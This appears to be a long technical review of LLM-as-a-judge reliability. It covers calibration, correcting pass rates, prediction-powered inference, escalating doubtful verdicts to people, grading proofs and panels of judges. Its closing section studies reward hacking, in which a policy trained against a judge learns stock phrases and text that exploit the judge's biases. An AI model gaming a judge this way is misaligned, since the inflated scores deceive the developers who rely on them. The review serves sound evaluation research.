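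A calibration curve fitted to one kind of task can fail on another. Afrin and Shihab tested this with thirteen judges and eight kinds of task, including arithmetic, coding and summarisation. The judges gave the probability that an answer was correct, and automatic rules supplied most of the labels. In the main experiment, which used eight small judges, Platt scaling fitted on one task worsened the Brier score on another 34% of the time. Temperature scaling worsened it 13% of the time when fitted on a different task, and 9% of the time when fitted on just 16 labelled answers from the same task.

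That last method reduced the average Brier score from 0.414 to 0.243, a large improvement but hardly better than the 0.25 a judge would get by always answering 50%. Most of the gain must have come from making weak judges less confident. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at 0.232, and Platt scaling fitted on other tasks worsened its score by 0.052 on average. Fitting on 16 labels from the new task improved it by the same amount.

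Recalibration can also make an existing threshold unsuitable, so developers need to choose the threshold again afterwards. In one test, the judges' verdicts counted only if the probability was at least 0.5. Platt scaling fitted on other tasks pushed many scores below that cut-off. The share of answers accepted fell from 74% to 37%, and the average decision loss rose from 0.507 to 0.728.

A single curve treats all rationales with the same score alike. Suppose a judge gives 0.8 to equal numbers of short and long rationales, and people pass 90% of the short ones but only 70% of the long ones. The score is right on average, but too low for the short rationales and too high for the long ones. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) treats biases towards length, position and a judge's own model family as errors of this kind. Its method corrects scores for many groups at once using a numerical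 representation of the text, so it can correct some biases that nobody has specified. The theoretical guarantee is stronger, however, if the method is given each item's group. On five preference datasets, the method reduced these errors and made the judges more accurate.

### Correcting a pass rate

Developers often want to know what share of a model's rationales is sound, and the share that a judge passes is usually a biased estimate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct it with a formula from medical screening. Let θ be the true pass rate. The judge's sensitivity, q₁, is the share of sound rationales that it passes, and its specificity, q₀, is the share of unsound ones that it fails. The judge passes some rationales correctly and some by mistake, so its observed pass rate is

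p = θ·q₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

If sensitivity is 0.9, specificity is 0.7 and the judge passes 60% of rationales, the true share of sound rationales is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 50%. For example, if 50 of 100 rationales are sound, the judge passes 45 of the sound ones and 15 of the unsound ones, which makes 60. The same judge would underestimate a very good model, passing only 84% of its rationales if 90% were sound. The two kinds of error cancel out when 75% are sound.

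If a judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for two models, it ranks them in the right order, but its errors shrink the measured difference between them. With the rates above, a true lead of 10 points appears as 6.

The judge's error rates may also differ between models. Suppose a second model has the same true pass rate of 50% but writes more fluently, so the judge rejects only half of its unsound rationales (a specificity of 0.5). Out of 100 rationales, the judge passes 45 sound ones and 25 unsound ones. The second model appears to pass 70% of the time and the first model 60%, although they are equally good.

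Correcting both models' scores with the first model's error rates widens the false lead. The fluent model's 70% becomes (0.7 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6, or 67%, and the lead grows from 10 points to 17. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the growth depends on J = q₀ + q₁ − 1, the denominator of the formula. The closer the judge is to guessing, the closer J is to zero and the more the correction magnifies any mismatch in error rates.

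Error rates can change even when the judge and the model stay the same. In the Counterexample Game, Opus wrongly accepted 96 of 204 counterexamples, or 47%, and accepted a higher share of the good ones. At those rates, it should accept at least 47% of any large set. But late in the game it accepted only 17 to 30%, so the formula would give a negative pass rate. The 47% estimate comes from only 60 counterexamples, mostly from early rounds, but Opus was probably also better at rejecting the bad ones that came later.

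### Confidence intervals and prediction-powered inference

A corrected pass rate has two sources of uncertainty, because both the judged rationales and the human-labelled ones are samples. Lee and colleagues estimate the variance as

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²·q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²,

where n is the number of rationales that only the judge has graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers that people have labelled unsound and sound. Suppose n is 1,000 and people have labelled 100 of each. With the judge above, the 95% confidence interval is 50% plus or minus 10 points. If the judge graded a million more rationales, this would shrink only to about 9 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the human labels.

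Estimating the pass rate from 200 human labels alone would give an interval of plus or minus 7 points. Lee and colleagues work out when the judge is worth using with this correction. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, even if the judge can grade unlimited rationales. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena preferences, including Claude Opus 4.6, was good enough, although GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

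Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the human labels more efficiently. Instead of estimating sensitivity and specificity, it measures how far the judge's pass rate is from the human one on the labelled rationales, and subtracts that difference from the judge's pass rate on the rest:

θ̂ = p̂ − (1/m) Σ_j (Ŷ_j − Y_j).

Here p̂ is the judge's pass rate on the unlabelled rationales, m is the number of labelled rationales, and Ŷ_j and Y_j are the judge's and the person's verdicts on them (1 for pass, 0 for fail). If the judge passes 60% of the unlabelled rationales and 62% of the labelled ones, but people pass 51% of the labelled ones, then the judge's pass rate is 11 points too high and the estimate is 60 − 11 = 49%.

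PPI++ refines PPI with a weight, λ, that controls how much the estimate relies on the judge. The estimate is the human pass rate on the labelled set plus λ times the difference between the judge's pass rates on the two sets. With λ = 0.5, it is 51 + 0.5 × (60 − 62), or 50%. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 leaves the judge out. PPI++ uses the λ that minimises the estimate's variance, so a poor judge has little influence.

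Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that for large samples PPI has a lower variance than the correction based on sensitivity and specificity. Applying the formulas to the judge above, with 1,000 judged rationales and 200 labelled ones, gives these 95% intervals:

| Method | Estimate and margin |
|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate, uncorrected | 60% ± 3.0 |
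| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | 50% ± 10.3 |
| 200 human labels, no judge | 50% ± 6.9 |
| PPI | 50% ± 6.8 |
| PPI++ | 50% ± 5.7 |

The uncorrected estimate has the narrowest interval, but that interval excludes the true value of 50%. PPI++ gives the best result, though adding 1,000 verdicts from a judge this weak improves only a little on using the human labels alone.

PPI needs the labelled rationales to be a random sample of those the developer wants to evaluate. Suppose a developer reuses an old labelled set in which 80% of the rationales are sound. The judge would pass 78% of that set, 2 points too few, so PPI would raise the new estimate from 60% to 62% when the truth is 50%. The correction by sensitivity and specificity would still give 50%, as long as those two rates had not changed. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason, but it also has problems when the rates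 differ between models.

Fiedler compared the methods on multiple-choice questions with known answers, using Mistral Large as the judge. The table shows the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B minus that of Qwen 2.5 7B, in percentage points with 95% intervals.

| Method | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Corrected, same error rates for both models | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
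| Corrected, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++ | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, the uncorrected verdicts ranked the wrong model higher, and the shared correction more than doubled the error in the estimated difference between the models. The judge was close to guessing on Gemma's answers, with a J of 0.09, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's. PPI++ ranked the models correctly but overestimated the difference, and even its interval missed the true value. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between models.

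### How overconfident judges are

Pass rates describe a whole set of rationales. To decide which individual verdicts to trust, a developer needs the judge's confidence in each one, and there are several ways to get it:

- **Token probability**: the probability that the model assigns to the verdict it gives.
- **Stated confidence**: a number that the judge writes when the prompt asks for one.
- **Repeated sampling**: the share of several runs that give the most common verdict.
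- **Activation probe**: a small model that predicts from the judge's internal activations whether its verdict is right.

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on JudgeBench. When the models stated their own confidence, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.12 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.18 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.39 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o often gave a confidence above 90% but was right on only half the pairs. Its ECE was even higher when confidence was measured by token probability (0.45) or repeated sampling (0.47). Repeated sampling treats agreement across runs as confidence, so a judge that makes the same mistake on every run gets a high confidence score.

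Some of these figures may exaggerate the problem. Mistral Nemo's accuracy was 20%, when guessing between two responses should give about 50%, so the scoring probably counted more than wrong choices as errors. It may have included missing verdicts, for example, or verdicts that changed with the order of the responses.

In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained activation probes on about 23,000 labelled pairs, with the Brier score as the loss. The probe reads the judge's activations at the last token, so it needs only one run of the judge, while repeated sampling needed ten. The table shows expected calibration error (ECE) for a prompted Llama 70B judge and for J1-70B, a trained judge that also started from a Llama model.

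| Method | JudgeBench, Llama | JudgeBench, J1 | RewardBench, Llama | RewardBench, J1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.145 | 0.155 | 0.045 | 0.078 |
| Repeated sampling | 0.224 | 0.182 | 0.041 | 0.031 |
| Activation probe | 0.077 | 0.074 | 0.067 | 0.140 |

The probes did best on JudgeBench, where the questions are hard, but worse than the other methods on RewardBench. Judges are right much more often on RewardBench, so high confidence is usually justified there and the probes are too cautious. The stated confidence of J1, a trained judge, was slightly worse calibrated than the prompted model's on both benchmarks.

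Despite their low ECE, the probes did not reliably identify wrong verdicts. On JudgeBench, a right verdict by J1-70B got more confidence than a wrong one 63% of the time with the probe, 62% with stated confidence and 60% with token probability, compared with 50% for guessing. The probe's main advantage was confidence that reflected the judge's overall error rate. But it requires access to the model's activations and a set of verdicts known to be right or wrong, and developers may have to retrain it whenever they retrain the judge.

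### Passing doubtful verdicts to people

If confidence is at least partly informative, a developer can keep the judge's confident verdicts and send the rest to people. Judges are overconfident, so a threshold of 90% confidence does not ensure 90% agreement with human raters. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses human labels to choose the threshold instead.

The method starts with a very high confidence threshold. It uses the labelled items above that threshold to calculate an upper limit on the judge's true rate of disagreement with people, allowing for sample size, and lowers the threshold step by step as long as this limit stays below the target. Suppose the target is at most 10% disagreement, with a 90% chance of meeting it. If people disagree with 12 of 200 confident verdicts, the upper limit is about 9% and the threshold can go lower. If they disagree with 16, the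 limit is about 11% and the search stops, even though the observed rate is only 8%.

Jung and colleagues get better confidence estimates by prompting the judge five times, each time with examples of a different person's preferences, and averaging the resulting probabilities. On one set of chat responses, this reduced GPT-4 Turbo's expected calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095. However, examples with random labels reduced it to 0.113, so most of the improvement came from averaging over different prompts rather than imitating particular people.

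Their full system uses a cheap judge first and passes items to stronger judges when confidence is low. On Chatbot Arena, with a target of 85% agreement with people, it gave a verdict on 63% of the pairs and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random trials. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people on only 78% of pairs when it had to judge them all. When the researchers accepted GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts wherever its own probability was at least 85%, it met the target in 0.1% of trials.

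The remaining 37% of pairs would go to people, who may also find them hard. When the researchers collected several human labels per pair, the majority choice had 82% support on average among pairs the system left undecided, and 90% among the rest. One person's opinion may therefore not be enough to settle the undecided pairs.

The guarantee applies to average agreement across all the verdicts the judge keeps. Suppose 10% of those verdicts are about proofs, and people disagree with 60% of the proof verdicts and 4% of the rest. Overall disagreement is then 9.6%, which meets a 10% target even though the judge does worse than a coin toss on proofs.

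The guarantee also assumes that the labelled items and the new ones are random samples from the same population. Jung and colleagues tested one violation of this assumption by choosing the threshold on responses from some models and applying it to responses from others. The system still met its target in over 90% of trials and gave slightly fewer verdicts. But all the responses came from the same chat website, so the test is weak evidence of how the system would perform after a move from everyday questions to philosophical arguments, or to rationales from a model trained to please the judge. If the judge is confidently wrong on the new material, the system will keep those verdicts and nobody will review them.

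When the data changes, collecting more unlabelled rationales can't show whether the judge's scores still match how often answers are correct. Afrin and Shihab prove this with two situations in which the judge gives identical scores, but 25% of the answers are correct in one and 75% in the other. Any probability a method assigns must be wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of them. A developer therefore needs people to check a random sample of all the new verdicts, including the confident ones.

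## Judging reasoning when the judge does not know the answer

A judge with no reference has to find errors itself, and it tends to miss those it would have made. Suppose a firm leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023, paying $3,000 upfront and $9,000 at the end of each lease year. The lease costs $21,000 in total, or $10,500 a year, and nine months of it fall in 2023, so the expense for 2023 is $7,875. A judge that overlooks the April start would calculate $10,500, so it would pass a rationale that makes the same mistake and might fail the correct one.

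### Questions the judge can and cannot answer

The lease question comes from a benchmark that Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) built for *No Free Labels*. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with worked solutions, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. They found that 15 of the MT-Bench reference answers for these questions, all written by GPT-4, were wrong or badly reasoned. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each response as correct or incorrect with the human-written solution in front of them. The researchers dropped the 14% of responses on which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

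Five of the six models then served as judges. Each judge had also answered the questions, so the researchers could measure its agreement with people separately on the questions it got right and those it got wrong. The table shows Cohen's κ for picking the correct response from a pair. "Own" means the judge used its own answer as the reference.

| Judge | Answered correctly: no reference | Own | Human | Answered wrongly: no reference | Own | Human |
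|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Without a reference, every judge agreed with human raters far less on the questions it had answered incorrectly itself. Giving GPT-4o a human-written solution raised its κ on those questions from 0.30 to 0.83, so the responses were not especially hard to grade for a judge that had the answer. The questions are probably harder in general, which could by itself lower agreement when the judge has no reference.

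Writing its own answer first helped each judge only on questions it could answer correctly. On the others, it was comparing the responses with a wrong answer, and there is weaker evidence that this made its judgments worse. GPT-4o's κ on these questions fell from 0.30 to 0.16, but each figure had a margin of error of almost 0.1, and Phi-4's κ did not change. The experiment tested only prompted judges, but the result matters for trained judges such as J1, which learned to write its own reference answers.

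A reference has to be correct, but it doesn't have to be written by a person. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges' average κ was 0.69 with human references, 0.61 with human-checked answers from GPT-4o, and 0.46 with no reference. An unrelated reference from another question gave 0.50. When the researchers edited the human references to make them slightly wrong, κ fell to 0.21, much worse than with no reference. The judges sometimes identified the error and overruled the reference.

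A correct reference can also mislead a judge if it is only one of several good answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examined 26 answers that annotators considered factually correct even though they did not match the references. Judges given only the references scored these answers 0.29 to 0.34 on average, while judges given retrieved facts instead scored them 0.65 to 0.78. A match with the reference was much more trustworthy than a mismatch. Pass/fail judges with references wrongly passed 5 of 624 answers and wrongly failed 66.

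*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) similarly concludes that a reference helps when it gives the only acceptable answer and harms when it is one of many. On 500 pairs, a judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on good and bad items) was 0.92 with a reference answer and 0.65 with no help. Part of this gain arises because correct answers often repeat the reference. On summaries, which people can write in many ways, the reference seemed to make the judge flag more correct sentences, but the increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods.

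### Mathematical proofs

Proofs are a good test of reference-free grading because they often have no final answer to compare, but experts can still check every step. When there is a final answer, a language model can now easily compare it with a reference. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes MathArena, a platform that tests models on mathematics, where the judge's verdicts on final answers matched the true labels 99.65% of the time.

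Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, measured how adding a reference proof changes Gemini 2.5 Pro's grading of proofs on a scale of 0 to 7. They used 385 proofs by various models from MathArena, and 90 that Gemini itself had written for problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist. They took reference proofs from an online forum, where a problem often has several different solutions. The grader sorted these into groups and used the group most similar to the proof it was grading. In the fuller version, it also broke the reference into its main ideas and divided the 7 points among them to make a rubric.

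| What the grader had | MathArena: correlation | Average error | Within 1 point | Shortlist: correlation | Average error | Within 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem and proof only | 0.66 | 2.32 | 32% | 0.60 | 1.76 | 50% |
| Similar reference proof | 0.71 | 2.27 | 29% | 0.70 | 1.58 | 51% |
| Reference proof and rubric | 0.73 | 1.49 | 63% | 0.73 | 1.26 | 66% |

On the MathArena proofs, the unaided grader's scores were less accurate than giving every proof the same grade, despite a correlation of 0.66. Giving every proof the average human grade would have produced an average error of 1.87 points, and giving every proof the most common grade would have been within one point 56% of the time. The grader could tell complete proofs from incomplete ones, which accounts for much of the correlation, but it scored weak proofs too high because it almost never gave less than 3.

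Mahdavi and colleagues explain this by arguing that a grader giving partial credit to an unfinished proof has to know how far its approach is from succeeding, and that knowing a different solution is not enough to judge this. On the MathArena proofs, adding a reference improved the ranking of proofs but barely reduced the average error. The error fell much more with the rubric, which states how much each step is worth. Averaging several runs of the same grader did not consistently improve the results, so the extra computation does not explain the gain. Gemini graded its own proofs on the shortlist problems, so some of its overly high scores there could come from a bias toward its own output.

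References may matter most for cheaper judges. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave judges a correct proof for each problem and compared their pass/fail decisions with those of experts on 200 proofs. Two inexpensive open models agreed with the experts on 87.5% and 86% of proofs, compared with 85.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 84% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Grayzel contrasts this with a 2026 study by Naik and colleagues, in which judges had no reference and the cheap ones were about 10% less accurate than the best models. The two studies used different proofs, but the contrast fits the idea that a reference gives weak judges information they can't work out themselves.

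Judge models can grade too generously even when they have a good rubric. For *QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours grading more than 1,300 proofs of university-level problems on a scale from 0 to 1. Seven judge models graded the same proofs with rubrics that the experts had refined for each problem. Claude Opus 4.5's average scores were up to 0.18 too high, and Llama 4 Maverick's were up to 0.36 too high. Llama passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%, so Llama must have passed at least about 70% of the proofs that the experts failed.

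*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) tested 20 models on a harder kind of proof. The researchers took correct solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted subtle errors, such as using a lemma without justifying it. Each error was meant to lower the grade by a particular number of points. The models received either a reference solution and marking scheme or only the problem and the proof. Two experts who graded all 48 proofs gave the same grade 58% of the time and came within a point of each other 85% of the time. Their quadratic weighted kappa, a version of κ that penalises larger disagreements more, was 0.76. No model agreed with the human grades that closely. The 48 proofs came from only six problems, so the gap could be larger or smaller on other problems.

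Ospanov and colleagues also tried to make grading easier by having the judge evaluate arguments for particular grades. The model writes a defence of each grade from 0 to 7, and then repeatedly picks one and rates how fair it is. At round t it picks the grade g with the highest value of

μ̂_g + c√(2 ln t / N_g),

where μ̂_g is the average rating so far, on a scale from 0 to 1, N_g is how often it has tested that grade, and c controls how much it explores. Suppose that at round 12, with c = 0.25, grade 3 has an average of 0.7 after four tests and grade 5 has 0.6 after one. Their values are 0.98 and 1.16, so the model tests grade 5 next. This method improved quadratic weighted kappa by 26.4% over an earlier grader and reduced grading error by 14%. It can't help with a flaw that the model never sees, because the same model writes all the defences and rates them.

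DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025) trained a verifier to grade proofs and a second model to check the verifier's criticisms. Checking the criticisms matters because a verifier can invent a flaw in a bad proof and still give the right score. Examining one alleged flaw is easier than examining a whole proof, but it doesn't reveal flaws the verifier overlooked. Dekoninck and colleagues report that another DeepSeek model, using the DeepSeekMath-V2 system, scored 86% on the 2025 Putnam, a contest for university students, which would have placed it among the top three contestants. The contest's official jury graded the proofs, so the score is good evidence about their quality but only indirect evidence about the verifier.

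Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing questions for which they already know what a bad response looks like. One MathArena benchmark asks models to prove statements that recent papers have shown to be false. Any claimed proof must be wrong, so the judge only has to recognise whether the response claims one. On 100 responses, its verdicts matched a person's 95 times, and in three of the other five cases the person had made the mistake. The benchmark measures whether a model admits that it can't prove something, but it doesn't measure the quality of proofs of true statements.

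### Panels of judges

Another remedy is to use several judges, in the hope that one will notice what the others miss. The result depends on how the developer combines their grades. If three judges give a proof 3, 5 and 6 out of 7, the median is 5 and the minimum is 3. The median reaches a pass mark when at least two judges would pass the proof, as in a majority vote, while the minimum reaches it only when all three would.

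*GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, uses the median of three judges' grades to limit the effect of one unusually harsh or lenient grade. The median does not help if all the judges are too generous. MathArena's 2026 panel took the lowest grade instead, because its developers had found that judges tend to give too much credit.

That panel, made up of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded proofs from the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad using rubrics that people had heavily revised. Gemini first rewrote every proof in a standard format to reduce the influence of style. If the three scores were close, the panel took the lowest. Otherwise, each judge read all three evaluations and graded again, and the panel took the lowest new score. (Dekoninck and colleagues intended a one-point threshold for "close", but a bug made it two.) People then reviewed every grade.

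| Author of the proofs | After human review | Panel | GPT-5.4 alone | Claude Opus 4.6 alone | Gemini 3.1 Pro alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.8% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 80.4% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 46.4% | 47.0% | 58.9% | 66.1% |

The panel's totals were within a point of the human-reviewed totals, but so were GPT-5.4's on its own. The panel's advantage is that nobody had to know beforehand which judge was best. The human grades were not independent of the panel, because the reviewers could read the judges' explanations. On two geometry problems with pages of algebra, the reviewers assumed that the three judges had together found every flaw, so a flaw that all three missed would not have affected the final grades.

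In August 2026, Grayzel compared the two voting rules on 1,000 proofs that people had graded independently. The judges were three cheap open models with reference proofs, and a pass meant at least 6 out of 7. People passed 341 of the proofs and failed 659. The published rates imply these counts:

| Judge or rule | Failed proofs that it passed | Good proofs that it passed | Agreement with people |
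|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63 | 277 | 87.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | 303 | 84.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 183 | 325 | 80.1% |
| Majority of the three | 107 | 311 | 86.3% |
| All three must pass it | 45 | 265 | 87.9% |

A majority vote let through more bad proofs than DeepSeek did alone, because two lenient judges could outvote a strict one. Requiring all three judges to pass a proof more than halved the number of bad proofs that passed, but it also rejected 46 more good ones. Overall agreement differed only slightly between the two rules, within the margin of error. A developer choosing proofs to publish or train on would probably prefer the unanimous rule, while one looking for promising attempts for people to check later would lose fewer of them under the majority rule. Even under the unanimous rule, people had failed about one in seven of the proofs that passed.

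### Errors that judges share

A panel of judges helps less when its members make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three judges misses a certain kind of flaw 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three miss it 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. If they always miss the same cases, all three miss it 20% of the time, and the panel catches no more of these flaws than one judge would.

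Grayzel's figures show that the errors of a real panel of judges can be far from independent. DeepSeek passed 9.6% of the bad proofs, GPT-OSS 18.2% and Gemma 27.8%. If those errors were independent, all three judges would have passed about 0.5% of the bad proofs, or three of the 659, but they all passed the same 45. Those 45 were among the 63 bad proofs that DeepSeek passed.

This can happen even if the models do not share a blind spot. Any judge is more likely to be wrong about a proof that is close to passing. The judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so a proof that a person gave 5 could easily get a 6 from all three. In some cases the human grade may also be wrong. Whatever the cause, multiplying the judges' error rates would make this panel look about fourteen times safer than it was.

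Judges make the same errors on other material too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared three language models with Jev, a cheaper and faster kind of judge. On the 92 medical items that Jev got wrong, the language models repeated its wrong answer in 56% of their verdicts, about twice the 28% expected if their errors were independent. The median of the three language models never beat the most accurate single judge on any dataset and was up to 12.8 points behind it. This comparison somewhat favours the single judge, because the study picked it by its accuracy on the same items.

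A judge is especially likely to share errors with the model it is grading when they are the same model. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges passed wrong responses more often when the responses were their own. The difference was largest when the judges had no reference or used their own answer as one, and a human-written reference reduced it. This self-preference can arise without the judge recognising its own style, because a model that gets $10,500 for the cost of the lease will also approve that answer when judging.

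The MathArena results show why self-preference is hard to separate from ordinary leniency. Gemini scored its own proofs 11 points too high, but it scored Claude's 19 points too high. Claude overrated its own proofs by 12 points and Gemini's by 6, but Claude's proofs were the weakest of the three and so had the most room for undeserved credit. GPT-5.4 overrated its own proofs by less than a point. Three models and six problems are too few to establish a general pattern, but choosing judges from different companies does not make them strict.

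Human labels can correct for such biases, as in prediction-powered inference. But *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that when the judge is no better than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half. A developer who would need 1,000 human verdicts to measure a new model's accuracy without a judge would still need at least 500 with one. Developers of the strongest models usually face this limit because no better judge exists.

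### Questions with no answer to check

Unlike the validity of a proof, which experts can settle, the value of a research proposal is a matter of judgement, and the only available standard is what experienced people prefer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can predict those preferences for proposals in AI safety. Researchers scored proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps only the 92 comparisons in which they reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

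With 92 pairs, the 95% confidence interval around 60% runs from about 50% to 70%. The model was worse than the human estimate and may have been only slightly better than guessing. This is more striking because researchers dropped the pairs they were unsure about, so the remaining choices should have been easier.

One reader of the forum post announcing *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. If so, the benchmark measures agreement with first impressions that some discussion has improved. A proposal's real value would become clear only after someone carried it out.

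GPT-6 Astra did much better in a similar test. For *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas from 12 fields on six qualities, including novelty, importance and soundness. The experts' scores had an average correlation of 0.57 with each other and 0.59 with GPT-6 Astra's. A weaker judge, Qwen3.8-27B, reached 0.43. Judges could still improve, because if 0.57 is the reliability of one expert, a perfect judge's correlation with a single expert would be about 0.75.

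The two results may differ because the tasks differ. In TASTE, the judge chooses between two proposals that a researcher might consider. The ideas in InsightPro came from six AI systems and may have varied more in quality, which would make the ratings easier to match. GPT-6 Astra had also generated the ideas it was judging. If it overrated them all equally, the correlation would not change.

Where experts disagree, agreement between models is a risky substitute. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), two sets of human annotators labelled 90 items from an astronomy study using only paper abstracts, and their κ was 0.17. Two leading models from different companies had a κ of 0.60 with each other, but no model agreed well with either set of people. One set of human labels came from a single non-expert, which explains some of the human disagreement. The models'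 agreement could come from similar training as easily as from both being correct, and the labels can't distinguish the two explanations. The study concludes that the categories need redesigning, with fewer options and criteria that people can check.

### Judging the argument without knowing the conclusion

LMCA rests on the view that a judge can be useful even on questions nobody can answer, because people can agree about an argument while disagreeing about its conclusion. A reader can see many flaws without knowing who is right. If someone argues that free will does not exist because most of its defenders were religious, a reader needs no position on free will to see that the conclusion doesn't follow. The same is true of contradictions, words that change meaning halfway through an argument, and attacks on claims the other side never made.

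Knowing the conclusion can also help less than it seems to, because a judge with the right answer still needs to know which steps are valid, as in the example of the cancelled sixes. On this view, the judges in *No Free Labels* did badly because they lacked the accounting or arithmetic needed to check the steps, which also led them to the wrong final answer. A judge could have the knowledge to check a philosophical argument even though philosophers have not settled the question.

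The proof results support this only in part. Gemini could often recognise a complete proof without a reference, which suggests that checking steps one by one can work. But it failed to judge how much an incomplete argument had achieved. Most philosophical arguments are incomplete in this sense, because they make a conclusion more or less plausible without proving it, so a grader has to weigh how much a gap matters. In InsightPro, experts agreed least on soundness, and it was the only quality on which GPT-6 Astra agreed with them less than they agreed with each other.

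TASTE is weak evidence against the opposing view, because choosing a proposal largely means predicting which research will succeed. A researcher can follow every step of a proposal's reasoning and still get that prediction wrong. A more direct test would have a judge grade arguments about questions it can't answer, some of which experts have settled and some of which remain open. If the judge agreed with experts equally well on both kinds of question, after allowing for noise in the experts' ratings, the lack of a known answer would not be the main obstacle.

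## What happens when models are trained to please the judge

A judge can supply the reward for training another model, called the policy. The policy writes responses, the judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A judge that does well on a fixed set of test rationales can still fail at this job, because training keeps changing what the policy writes to raise its score. The policy may end up writing rationales unlike any in the test, including some that score well only because of the judge's weaknesses.

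### Why a good test result is not enough

Most of the experiments below use a training algorithm called GRPO. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses, the judge gives them rewards r_1, r_2 and so on, and each response gets an advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / sd(r).

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose a policy writes eight rationales for one problem, and the judge gives seven of them a 6. The eighth is no better, but it contains a stock phrase that the judge overrates, so it gets a 9. Its advantage is 2.6 and the others' is −0.4, so the phrase becomes more common. If one test rationale in a thousand contains the phrase, overrating it can lower the judge's test accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, but training can still spread the phrase to every rationale the policy writes.

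*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the judge's score as a sum,

J = r_true + B + ε,

where r_true is the real quality of the response, B is the effect of the judge's biases and ε is noise. Reward hacking occurs when training raises B while r_true stays level or falls. A high correlation with human ratings shows that B and ε were small compared with the differences in quality among the test rationales. It doesn't show how large B could become in text that a policy has learned to write because it raises B.

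According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), real quality tends to improve at first and then often gets worse, even as the reward keeps rising. This is usually called over-optimisation.

### Similar agreement, different policies

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied over-optimisation by using scores from a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as a stand-in for the truth. The model scored responses from 0 to 9, producing about 164,000 examples for training smaller Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. These judges supplied the reward for three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters. gpt-oss-120b then graded the policies' responses to 1,000 new instructions.

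Some judges learned to give a score immediately. Others learned to reason first by imitating the stand-in's written reasoning and scores, then training with a squared-error reward. Reasoning usually improved a judge's agreement with the stand-in before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning made the two kinds of judge much closer in agreement with the stand-in, but they had very different effects on the policies.

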